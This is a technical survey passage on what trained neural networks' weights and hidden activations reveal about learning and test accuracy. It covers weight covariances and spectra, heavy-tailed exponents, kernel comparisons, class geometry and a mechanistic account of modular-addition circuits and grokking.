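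In modular addition, the two versions reached 100 per cent test accuracy with different matrices. Both matrices were block circulant, meaning that each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that random matrices with this structure are enough for good predictions, which would mean that performance depends on the structure rather than on the particular entries that training produces.

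### Drawing new weights from the covariance

If the covariances contain everything a network has learned, replacing its weights with new ones randomly drawn with the same covariances should preserve its accuracy. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard et al., 2023) tested this on deep networks.

The axes of a hidden layer have no fixed meaning. Two wide networks trained from different initial weights can have nearly the same kernel in their first hidden layer while their activations differ by a rotation $A$. Each network's second-layer weights are adapted to its own first layer, so using them in the other network without rotating them would produce the wrong preactivations.

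Guth and colleagues therefore choose a wide reference network and find, for each layer of another network, the rotation that brings its activations closest to those of the reference on average. After this alignment they can average the weight covariances of several networks. To build a new network, they draw the first layer's weights from a Gaussian with the learned covariance and compute its activations. They then find the rotation $A$ from these activations to the reference, and draw the next layer as

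$$W=Z\,\hat C^{1/2},\qquad \hat C=A^{\top}CA,$$

where $Z$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $C$ is the next layer's covariance in the reference coordinates. They repeat this for every hidden layer. The output weights also come from trained networks, after the corresponding rotation.

They call the result a Gaussian rainbow network and prove that its output approaches the same function as all layers widen, regardless of the random draw. The theorem covers networks built this way, but whether gradient descent produces such networks remains open.

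The main experiment used scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training changes only how the network combines its channels. With seven hidden layers, the trained networks reached 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas most methods with fixed hierarchical kernels stay below 83 per cent. When the networks were wide enough, those with resampled weights were about as accurate as the trained ones. Resampling destroys every relationship between individual hidden weights except the covariances and the alignment, so this accuracy does not depend on them. Guth and colleagues also found that training changed the covariances but left the random matrix $Z$ close to its initial value.

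Only a small part of each covariance matters for accuracy. In a network with three hidden layers of width 128, Guth and colleagues restricted the second layer's weights to about 30 leading directions of their covariance without losing accuracy.

Much of that part comes from the inputs rather than the labels. In the seven-layer network, the directions in which a layer's input activations varied most worked nearly as well as the leading directions of the weight covariance, especially in early layers. Labels mattered more in deeper layers. Unequal variances in the weights are therefore weaker evidence of task-specific learning on real images than in the case of one relevant direction, where the inputs had no structure of their own. Guth and colleagues note that the gradients of the learned function, which depend on the labels, approximate the covariances better.

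The Gaussian model becomes less accurate for narrow networks and harder datasets. Guth and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At the greatest width they tried, the differences between the aligned networks' activations in the last few layers were still as large as the activations themselves.

Gaussian resampling would also fail for Göring and colleagues' sparse-parity network, in which 9 of the 512 neurons are specialised. Suppose each of the nine has weights of ±½ on the four relevant inputs, and the others keep their initial variance of 1/35. The average weight variance on a relevant input then rises only from 0.029 to 0.032. Gaussian weights with this covariance would stretch the relevant inputs by less than 7 per cent, losing almost all of the advantage that the nine neurons provided.

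## Weight spectra as signs of learning and of test accuracy

Each eigenvalue of a weight covariance matrix is the mean squared weight of the neurons along the corresponding eigenvector. Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can compute the full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, without any data. Some researchers look for isolated large eigenvalues as evidence that training has added structure to random weights. Others claim that the shape of the spectrum predicts how accurate a network will be on new data.

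### Random weights and one learned direction

Take a layer with $d=250$ inputs and $N=1{,}000$ neurons, whose weights are independent with variance one. The true variance is the same in every direction, but the 250 eigenvalues are not all 1. With only 1,000 neurons, the measured variance is above 1 in some directions and below 1 in others by chance, and the eigenvectors include the most extreme directions. In large layers the eigenvalues fill an interval called the bulk, whose ends depend only on the ratio $r=d/N$:

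$$\lambda_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt r)^2 .$$

For $r=0.25$ the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 2.2 in this layer is therefore not evidence of learning, even though it is more than twice the true variance.

Now suppose training raises the variance along one direction $u$ from 1 to $s$ and leaves the others alone. The largest eigenvalue will exceed $s$, because the weights along $u$ also have chance correlations with the weights along other directions. For large layers, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ above the bulk has to satisfy

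$$\lambda=s\Bigl[1+r\Bigl\langle\frac{x}{\lambda-x}\Bigr\rangle_x\Bigr],$$

where the average is over the eigenvalues $x$ in the bulk. The right side falls as $\lambda$ grows, so it is largest at the upper edge of the bulk, where it equals $s(1+\sqrt r)$. A solution above the bulk exists only if this value is larger than the edge itself, $(1+\sqrt r)^2$, which requires $s>1+\sqrt r$. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the solution as

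$$\lambda_{\rm out}=s+\frac{r\,s}{s-1}.$$

With $r=0.25$, an added variance of 1 makes $s=2$ and produces an outlier at 2.5, just beyond the bulk. An outlier appears only when the added variance exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so an added variance of 0.4 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2.25, the same as for random weights. Physicists and statisticians call this threshold the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché.

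The outlier's eigenvector aligns only partly with the learned direction $u$. Donoho and colleagues' formula gives an overlap of about 0.77 for $s=2$, 0.46 for $s=1.6$, and zero at or below the threshold.

A network can therefore learn something without its weight spectrum showing outliers. In the linear network of the previous section, training multiplies the variance along the target direction by $q$. With $r=0.25$ and $q=1.4$, the predictions at any temperature above zero differ from those of the fixed kernel, but the spectrum looks random.

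A network can also solve sparse parity without any sign of it in the weight spectrum. Suppose again that nine of the 512 neurons in Göring and colleagues' network have weights of ±½ on the four relevant inputs, spread as evenly as possible over the sign patterns. These neurons raise the variance by at most about a fifth in any direction. With 35 inputs and 512 neurons, an outlier appears only if the variance rises by about a quarter.

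### How outliers leave the bulk during training

In a real network, the learned directions emerge gradually and depend on the initial random weights. Each training example changes a layer's weight matrix by a multiple of $g\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $g$ is the vector of gradients backpropagated to it. Each such product can create only one new direction, so a limited number of updates in a very wide layer moves a few eigenvalues and leaves the bulk where it was.

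The formulas above assume that the learned direction is independent of the random weights. This is false during training, because the gradient signals and activations have passed through those weights. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, extend dynamical mean-field theory, which tracks one representative neuron per layer, to handle this dependence. They first solve for the averages that describe training, then insert them into a matrix whose determinant is zero at the position of each outlier. The matrix has four rows for every update direction, so the amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of directions.

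The theory applies to nonlinear networks of any fixed depth in the limit of infinite width and makes a separate prediction for each hidden layer. Lauditi and colleagues tested it on a network with three hidden layers and ten inputs, using a target that depended on one input direction. The theory accurately predicted how the largest eigenvalues of the hidden weights grew. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths. In each network, a few outliers separated from a stable bulk, and the outliers moved in much the same way with 256 channels as with 2,048.

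A rough estimate shows why width matters so little here. A random $N\times N$ matrix with entries of variance one stretches vectors by at most a factor of about $2\sqrt N$. In mean-field scaling, an update is about $\eta\gamma\,g\phi^\top/\sqrt N$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of feature learning. The lengths of $g$ and $\phi$ are proportional to $\sqrt N$, so the update stretches vectors by a factor of up to about $\eta\gamma\sqrt N$. The ratio of learned to random stretching is then about $\eta\gamma/2$ at every width. Under standard scaling, where $\gamma=1/\sqrt N$, the ratio shrinks as the network widens.

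### Reusing a learning rate from a small network

Training a large network many times to find a good learning rate takes a lot of compute. Finding the best rate in a small network and reusing it in a large one would take much less, but under standard scaling the best rate changes with width. Maximal-update scaling (µP) sets the sizes of the initial weights, the outputs and the learning rates so that hidden activations change by the same amount at every width. For the networks here, it coincides with mean-field scaling. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the transfer of such settings from small to large models as one of theory's existing practical uses.

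Outliers matter for transfer because the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel limits the learning rate. For squared error, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigendirection with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, if the kernel changes little during the step. The error grows if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, so the largest stable learning rate is $2/\lambda_{\max}$. For a two-layer linear network whose inputs have equal variance in all directions, Lauditi and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are, up to a constant factor, those of

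$$\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top+\frac{|a|^2}{N}\,I .$$

The kernel is the weight covariance plus the same constant in every direction, so an outlier in the weights is also an outlier in the kernel. If training moves the top eigenvalue of the covariance from 2.25 to 9 while the added constant stays at 1, the largest stable learning rate falls from about 0.62 to 0.2. A learning rate chosen in a small network remains stable in a large one only if the outliers in both networks grow to a similar size.

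Lauditi and colleagues tested this in deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples were all comparable. Under µP, the top eigenvalue followed nearly the same path at every width after it left the bulk, and the largest stable learning rate hardly changed. Under standard scaling, both depended strongly on width. The theory correctly predicted where transfer worked or failed.

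In this regime, the loss varies with width even when the best learning rate does not. The top eigenvalue thus limits how fast a network can train, but two networks with the same top eigenvalue can differ in predictive accuracy.

These experiments demonstrate transfer across width only. Bordelon and Pehlevan also helped design CompleteP, a related scaling meant to keep training comparable across depths as well. The picture of a fixed bulk with a few outliers also fails for larger tasks. When Lauditi and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, the bulk itself shifted left and grew a tail on the right. The change was more pronounced in small language models trained on four billion tokens of web text.

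They attribute the difference to the number of outputs. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 here, while one of the trained models was only 768 neurons wide. Each output can contribute its own update directions, so together they can alter the whole spectrum. Lauditi and colleagues reproduce the effect in a linear network with many outputs after a single gradient step. In the infinitely wide limit, the upper edge of its spectrum is at

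$$\lambda_{\rm edge}=1+\gamma^2\bigl(1+\chi^{-1/2}\bigr)^2,$$

with $\chi$ the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and the learning rate set to one. For $\chi=4$ and $\gamma=1$, the edge is at 3.25, and a network gets close to this value once its width is much larger than about 3.3 times the input dimension. Stable learning rates could therefore still transfer between wide networks without isolated outliers. But a calculation for one step of a linear network is weak support for that conclusion in language models, which train for many thousands of steps.

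### Predicting accuracy from the tail

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney make a much stronger claim about spectra. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, good training leaves correlations of many sizes in the weights, and the large eigenvalues then thin out gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a bulk. They fit the density of these eigenvalues with a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha},$$

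between a lower cutoff, chosen to give the best fit, and the largest eigenvalue. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If the tail continued indefinitely, doubling $\lambda$ would halve the number of eigenvalues above it for $\alpha=2$ and divide it by eight for $\alpha=4$. According to the theory, layers with smaller exponents belong to better models.

To score a whole network with $L$ layers, they weight each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue and average:

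$$\hat\alpha=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\log\lambda_{\max,l}.$$

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that a smaller $\hat\alpha$ was associated with higher test accuracy in nearly every class of pretrained models, with a few counterexamples. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), Martin, Peng and Mahoney extended the comparison to hundreds of public models. They trained no models themselves and used accuracies published by others.

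Their most detailed results cover 34 image classifiers from four series. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains, for $\hat\alpha$ and two simpler measures, the log spectral norm and the log Frobenius norm, each averaged over layers. The spectral norm uses only the largest eigenvalue of each layer, and the Frobenius norm uses the sum of all eigenvalues.

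| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | $\hat\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The weighted exponent fits best in both ResNet series, but the spectral norm, which uses no exponent, fits better for VGG and DenseNet. All three measures rank the five ResNets and the four DenseNets correctly. The largest series, with 19 models, gives the best evidence that including the exponent helps.

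High correlations are easy to obtain in such comparisons because the models in a series differ mostly in depth, and the deeper ones tend to be more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth will then correlate with accuracy, even if it is unrelated to what the network learned. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain average of $\alpha$ predicts trends less well when depth changes. They recommend it instead for finding poorly trained models, which often cannot be distinguished from well-trained ones using the norms.

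### When depth and training settings vary together

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) studies models from a public contest to predict the accuracy of neural networks. The models varied in both depth and training settings. The paper splits $\hat\alpha$ into its two ingredients, the exponent and the scale of the weights. Exponents predicted accuracy well among models of the same depth trained with different settings, but could do poorly when models of different depths were pooled. Measures of scale did well on the pooled models but could fail among models of the same depth.

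This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 2.0 and 2.5 and accuracies of 80 and 78 per cent, while two deep ones have exponents of 3.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 90 and 88 per cent. At each depth, the network with the smaller exponent is more accurate, but across all four networks accuracy tends to rise with the exponent.

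Martin concludes that scale and shape carry complementary information, and that no single measure suits every comparison. This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the original claim, because a user choosing between two unfamiliar models now needs to know whether they differ in depth or in training to decide which measure to trust.

Another problem is that the scale part of $\hat\alpha$ can change when the network's predictions do not. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. However, the largest eigenvalue rises a hundredfold in the first of these layers and falls a hundredfold in the second. If their exponents are 2 and 4 respectively, the sum in $\hat\alpha$, using base-10 logarithms, falls by 4, which improves the score.

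### A theory for the exponent

The exponent alone doesn't change under such rescaling. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to explain why it should track accuracy. Their theory is semi-empirical, like some older methods in quantum chemistry that combine derived formulas with measured values. It starts from the teacher–student setup, replaces single weight vectors with weight matrices, and derives a formula for the quality of one layer that uses the trained layer's measured spectrum.

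Martin and Hinrichs identify an exponent of $\alpha=2$ as ideal and interpret smaller values as a sign of overfitting, whereas earlier work treated smaller exponents as better. They also derive a second condition for an ideal layer by taking what amounts to one step of the renormalisation group, a method from physics for removing weakly correlated details. They report excellent agreement with the theory's key assumptions in a three-layer network. In that network and in large pretrained models, layers that were close to ideal by one measure were generally close to ideal by the other.

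That last agreement is limited evidence about accuracy, since both measures come from the same spectrum. The proposed boundary is also hard to locate, because the claimed onset of overfitting lies at the edge of the range where the fitting method works well. Martin and colleagues describe the method as very good for exponents between 2 and 4 but imprecise outside that range. Martin and Hinrichs cite other work that uses layer exponents to set learning rates or to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. Such experiments can provide better evidence than correlations across trained models if the resulting networks are more accurate than networks adjusted by a rule that ignores the exponents.

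However, the eigenvalues alone cannot determine accuracy. Applying a random rotation of the inputs to a trained layer's weight vectors leaves the spectrum unchanged, along with $\alpha$ and $\hat\alpha$, but the layer then responds to the wrong directions, which generally ruins the network's predictions. Guth and colleagues' resampled networks kept their accuracy because the new weights had the right eigenvectors as well as the right eigenvalues. A defender of the exponent can answer that training never produces randomly rotated layers, and that the claim concerns only networks people actually train. The exponent would then be an indicator of successful training, useful as long as the models being compared resemble those on which it has been checked.

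Solvable models suggest how such an indicator could arise. Lauditi and colleagues cite analyses of two-layer networks with quadratic activations, whose final spectra range from a bulk with outliers to heavy tails. The structure of the target and the amount of data determine which spectrum appears and also affect the test error. So the spectrum and the error can be related in these networks without the exponent itself improving the predictions.

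## When hidden features change but predictions hardly do

Training can change a hidden layer in ways that depend on the labels without making the network predict better than a fixed kernel. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) studies a network for which one can calculate both the hidden changes and the predictions. The network has one hidden layer and standard scaling, and the analysis covers its state after long noisy training with weight decay, in the proportional regime, where $P/N$ stays fixed.

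### A fixed kernel with the same mean prediction

In this regime, the mean prediction is that of regression with the rescaled kernel $qK$. With $K(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs, it is

$$\bar f(x)=qK(x,X)\,(qK+TI)^{-1}y=K(x,X)\,\Bigl(K+\frac Tq I\Bigr)^{-1}y .$$

Multiplying the kernel by $q$ has the same effect on the mean prediction as dividing the temperature by $q$. For example, with $q=2$ and $T=0.1$, the mean prediction on every input is the same as that of the original kernel at $T=0.05$. Kernel regression with an adjusted ridge can therefore give the same mean predictions without training a hidden layer.

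Kernel regression uses only this mean, so it avoids the scatter of individual trained networks. In this theory, kernel regression with the right ridge therefore does at least as well as a single trained network.

### Small changes in many pairs of examples

The hidden layer still responds to the labels. With an initial variance of one for the output weights, the average product of a neuron's activations on examples $\mu$ and $\nu$ after training is

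$$\langle\phi_\mu\phi_\nu\rangle=K_{\mu\nu}-\frac qN\bigl[K(qK+TI)^{-1}K\bigr]_{\mu\nu}+\frac{\bar f_\mu\bar f_\nu}{qN},$$

where $\bar f_\mu$ is the mean output on example $\mu$. Both corrections are of order $1/N$, so each entry of the kernel matrix keeps its initial value as the network widens.

Corti and colleagues look for a quantity in which these small corrections add up. They take two equally large classes with labels $1$ and $-1$, average the vector of hidden activations over each class, and measure the distance $D$ between the two averages. Its mean square is

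$$\langle D^2\rangle=\frac{4N}{P^2}\sum_{\mu,\nu=1}^{P}y_\mu y_\nu\,\langle\phi_\mu\phi_\nu\rangle .$$

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, and the temperature is zero, so the mean outputs equal the labels. The last correction then raises the kernel entry by $1/(1000q)$ for two examples of the same class and lowers it by the same amount for two examples of different classes. The signs in the sum for $D^2$ make all these changes positive, so over a million pairs they add up to $1000/q$. Multiplying by $4N/P^2=0.004$ gives an increase of $4/q$ in the squared distance. At any temperature, the increase is $(\bar f_+-\bar f_-)^2/q$, where $\bar f_+$ and $\bar f_-$ are the average outputs on the two classes.

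If $N$ grows while $P$ stays fixed, the initial squared distance grows in proportion to $N$, and the increase becomes negligible by comparison. If $P/N$ stays fixed, the increase can be as large as the initial value.

The distance can also grow when the network has only memorised its examples. Suppose the 1,000 training inputs are so different that the kernel between any two is zero. For the activation function erf and summed inputs of variance one, each diagonal entry of $K$ is 0.465. The theory of rescaled kernels then gives $q = 1.47$, and training increases the squared class distance from about 1.9 to 4.6. But the mean prediction is zero for a new input that is equally unlike the training inputs, and the distance would grow in the same way if the labels were random.

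### The peak at intermediate temperature

Corti and colleagues therefore examine how the distance depends on temperature by evaluating the formula for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. As the temperature falls, the distance between the classes first grows and then shrinks. Replacing the labels with random ones almost removes this peak, which suggests that the peak depends on how the images relate to the labels. The peak becomes more prominent as $P/N$ increases and disappears in the infinite-width limit. Other ways of splitting CIFAR-10 and MNIST into two classes gave similar curves.

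The gap between the average outputs is largest at zero temperature, where it equals 2, yet the distance is smaller there than at its peak. According to the distance formula, this can happen only if $q$ is larger or if the negative correction, which is small for these images, has grown. At zero temperature, $q$ has no effect on the mean prediction. The distance formula contains only the fixed kernel, the labels, the temperature and $q$, all of which already appear in the prediction formula, so measuring the class distance adds no information about test error for someone who knows these quantities.

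The measure is also less useful when the classes differ strongly to begin with. For the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, the fixed kernel already reflects the labels, and the initial distance outweighs the changes from training.

### Correlated weights

Training also correlates the input weights of each neuron, which start out independent. Corti and colleagues calculated these correlations for 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, split into even-numbered and odd-numbered classes, using the erf activation and a temperature of 0.001. In 25 randomly chosen entries of the weight covariance, the change grew almost linearly with $P/N$. At $P/N=2$, the changes were no longer negligible compared with the initial variance of one.

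A rough argument from gradient descent gives the same dependence. The weights move at a speed proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$, so the product of two weight changes is proportional to $P/N$. For linear neurons, the correction to the covariance includes the growth along the error-weighted sum of training inputs described in the section on weight covariance. The neural feature ansatz compares this kind of structure with the network's gradients. Here the structure depends on the labels, but the mean prediction requires only $K$ and $T/q$.

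Corti and colleagues conclude that feature learning in these networks appears only in internal quantities, not in the mean prediction. Whether this counts as feature learning depends on the definition. Shang and colleagues also require the final predictor to use the new directions, and a predictor that a fixed kernel can reproduce seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

### Two kernels in deeper networks

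*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the kernel of the hidden activations from the effective kernel used to predict the outputs. The two are equal only in the fixed-kernel limit. In a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers and one output, the effective kernel is the fixed kernel multiplied by $L$ numbers, one per hidden layer.

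They derived this by treating each layer's random kernel as if it came from Gaussian activations, which is an approximation for nonlinear networks. They compared the theory with networks sampled from the posterior, using up to about ten hidden layers and roughly a thousand training examples. The two agreed very well overall, but the theory became less accurate when both the depth and the training set were large. Networks with more than five layers could also get stuck for long periods in states that were not the most probable.

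Baglioni and colleagues attribute better generalisation in mean-field scaling to lower variance in the predictions rather than to a better mean. However, their theory for fully connected networks with one output can only rescale the kernel as a whole, so it cannot describe a mean that improves because the kernel has grown in particular directions. Rubin and colleagues found such an improvement when they added a small nonlinearity to the teacher and the student. The variance explanation therefore applies where rescaling fits the trained networks, and may not carry over to tasks such as sparse parity.

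### Class separation during gradient training

The peak in temperature resembles an earlier finding about class separation during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to tell even from odd digits in 8,192 MNIST images. They scaled each image's hidden activations to length one and tracked the distance between the class centres and the spread within each class. During the first 30 to 40 passes through the data, the classes became more compact and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved closer together, but stayed better separated than before training.

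Temperature acts as the ridge in kernel regression, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that a larger ridge has nearly the same effect as stopping training earlier. Lowering the temperature is therefore somewhat like training for longer. But the two experiments differ greatly in the number of examples per hidden neuron, which was about 410 in Ciceri and colleagues' network and at most a few in the calculations above. Ciceri and colleagues also note that the rise and fall would be less visible without scaling the activations.

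The test error did nothing special at the turning point in class separation. At that point, the network still misclassified about 800 training images, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. About 85 per cent of these were the same in two runs from different initial weights, against 9 per cent expected by chance. With random labels, the classes never moved back towards each other. The turning point also appeared in networks with linear neurons, so it does not require nonlinear features.

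When Ciceri and colleagues removed the stragglers and retrained the network, the classes kept contracting and ended up more compact and better separated, but the test error was higher than after removing the same number of random images. The better separation did not necessarily cause the higher error, because stragglers tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, and removing them also removes information about that boundary.

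When Ciceri and colleagues added enough noise to the test images, removing the stragglers lowered the test error instead. The geometry of the training data in the hidden layer does not depend on the test images, so we cannot use it to predict which network will do better unless we also know what the test data look like.

The experiments mainly covered the first hidden layer of small, fully connected networks. Layers closer to the output behaved differently. In some small convolutional networks, the distance between the classes showed the same pattern, but their spread did not. Starting from very large weights removed the turning point, which may mark a change to lazy training.

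### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity accounts for the shape of the classes, which class distance does not measure. It is the largest number of groups of activations, per neuron in the layer, that a linear readout can separate. For single points with random labels, Elizabeth Gardner's theory of the perceptron gives a capacity of two, so a readout from 100 neurons can separate about 200 points. Capacity is lower for groups that are wide or extend in many directions, and is approximately a function of their effective radius and effective dimension.

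In *Understanding Feature Learning in Neural Networks via Manifold Capacity and Effective Geometry*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2024) propose measuring feature learning by the increase in manifold capacity. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different output scales. A larger scale makes training lazier, and capacity rose steadily as the scale decreased. In two-layer networks on synthetic data, stronger feature learning mainly reduced the manifolds' radius in one task and their dimension in another, so equal gains in capacity can come from different geometric changes.

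Chou and colleagues also tested how well VGG-11's features worked on new classes, using a few labelled images from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy improved as training moved away from the lazy regime but dropped again at the smallest output scales, even though capacity was still rising. Chou and colleagues attribute the drop to the effective radius, which had begun to grow again at those scales. Capacity is therefore a good indicator of how far training has moved from the lazy regime, but choosing the network with the highest capacity would not have given the best accuracy on the new classes. The effective radius was a better guide in this comparison, which involved one architecture and one way of varying the training.

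### Neural collapse

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It occurs in the last hidden layer late in training, when the network already classifies its training examples correctly. The activations of training examples from the same class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. One measure of this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, which is close to zero after collapse.

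This ratio is computed on the training examples and does not necessarily predict accuracy on new ones. A network with enough neurons could map 1,000 training images to ten points, one for each label, even if the labels were assigned at random. The ratio would be zero, but the network would classify only about 10 per cent of new images correctly. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* proposes an explanation for how the clusters form, but that explanation does not imply that clustering predicts test accuracy.

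### Fixed kernels that beat trained networks

Lee and colleagues compared trained networks with the kernels of their infinitely wide counterparts. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. On CIFAR-10, the kernels were more accurate than the fully connected networks, even when the networks used a large learning rate, weight decay or early stopping. The kernel $K$, which corresponds to training only the output weights, was usually more accurate than the tangent kernel.

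The gap for fully connected networks closed when Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks trained from different initial weights. Averaging reduces variance, so they concluded that variance was the main reason single networks did worse. We would expect this from the proportional theory, where the networks' predictions scatter around a mean equal to the prediction of a fixed kernel. They also tuned the ridge for every kernel, which would have absorbed any factor $q$. But they trained their networks on small batches rather than sampling from the posterior, so the agreement is only qualitative.

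Convolutional networks with pooling, which averages the activations over all positions in the image, gave the opposite result. Single networks did better than the corresponding kernels, and averages of several networks did much better than the best kernel. Averaging removes most of the variance, so the mean prediction itself must be better than the kernel's. Comparing averaged networks with a well-tuned fixed kernel is therefore a more direct test of whether training has improved the predictor than measuring distances or correlations in the hidden layer.

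Even then, the cause may not be a feature that only training can find. When Lee and colleagues preprocessed the images by partly equalizing their variance across directions, the pooled convolutional kernel came within 1 to 2 percentage points of the trained network. The choice of architecture mattered much more. With augmented training data, their best fixed kernel reached 62.4 per cent accuracy for fully connected networks and 84.8 per cent for convolutional networks with pooling.

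The comparison also depends on which method the architecture suits. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) reports 87.9 per cent accuracy for a kernel and at most about 83 per cent for a finite-width ReLU network, but the architectures were chosen to suit kernels. The paper also describes it as common for networks to outperform kernels, and suggests that deeper convolutional networks may gain more from training.

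Baglioni and colleagues' theory gives one reason why convolutional networks can gain more than fully connected ones. Their effective kernel compares patches of two images, and a matrix $q_{ij}$ weights the comparison between the patch at position $i$ in one image and the patch at position $j$ in the other. In the infinite-width limit, only patches at the same position count. At finite width, other pairs can also count, depending on the data. This changes the shape of the kernel, an effect that adjusting the ridge cannot reproduce. The calculation is for networks without pooling. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, such networks did worse than their kernels under plain training but better with weight decay and early stopping, which together raised their accuracy by a further 10 to 15 per cent.

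## Explaining circuits in trained networks

The averages so far describe how strongly a network responds to particular inputs or directions, but not how it computes its answers. Two equally accurate networks may use different methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the method directly by taking a trained network apart and testing what its pieces do. A circuit is a set of pieces that together carry out one computation. Modular addition is a good case for comparing the two approaches because researchers have reverse-engineered the circuit and also tried to derive it from a distribution of neurons.

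### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of $p$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this task with $p=113$. The training set was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon classified all of these correctly but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking.

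From the weights, they worked out that the network places the numbers on a circle. For a whole number $k$, let $\omega_k=2\pi k/p$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos(\omega_ka)$ and $\sin(\omega_ka)$, does the same for $b$, and multiplies these values to obtain the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b))=\cos(\omega_ka)\cos(\omega_kb)-\sin(\omega_ka)\sin(\omega_kb).$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies $k$. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The network doesn't need to calculate the remainder separately, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

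With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

This formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and using it in place of the actual scores lowered the test loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. The correct answers therefore depend causally on these five frequencies.

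They also tracked the loss during training with only the five frequencies kept, and with only those five removed. Both losses changed gradually before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training examples and then built the circuit, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised part.

### Deriving the waves from a neuron distribution

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive similar waves without taking a network apart. Their network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its summed input. A neuron has one weight $u_a$ for each possible first number and one weight $v_b$ for each possible second number, so its activation is

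$$(u_a+v_b)^2=u_a^2+v_b^2+2u_av_b .$$

Suppose both sets of weights are waves of the same frequency, $u_a=\cos(\omega_ka)$ and $v_b=\cos(\omega_kb)$. The last term is then $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))+\cos(\omega_k(a-b))$. The first part depends only on the sum $a+b$, and other neurons with shifted waves can cancel the second part, which depends on the difference.

To find out when such neurons appear, Rubin and colleagues use the posterior for long noisy training. As in the self-consistent equations for sparse parity, a neuron responds to the others only through the share of the target that the network still lacks, $1-m$. Let $r$ be the squared strength of frequency $k$ in each half of a neuron's weights. Up to a constant factor, the energy of that wave is

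$$p\Bigl[r-Ur^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}r^3\Bigr],\qquad U=\frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2(1-m)^2}{NT^2}.$$

The term $r$ comes from ordinary weight decay. The reward for fitting the labels is proportional to $r^2$ because both halves of the weights must contain the wave. Rubin and colleagues added the last term, a penalty on the sixth power of the wave's strength, which stops the weights from growing without limit.

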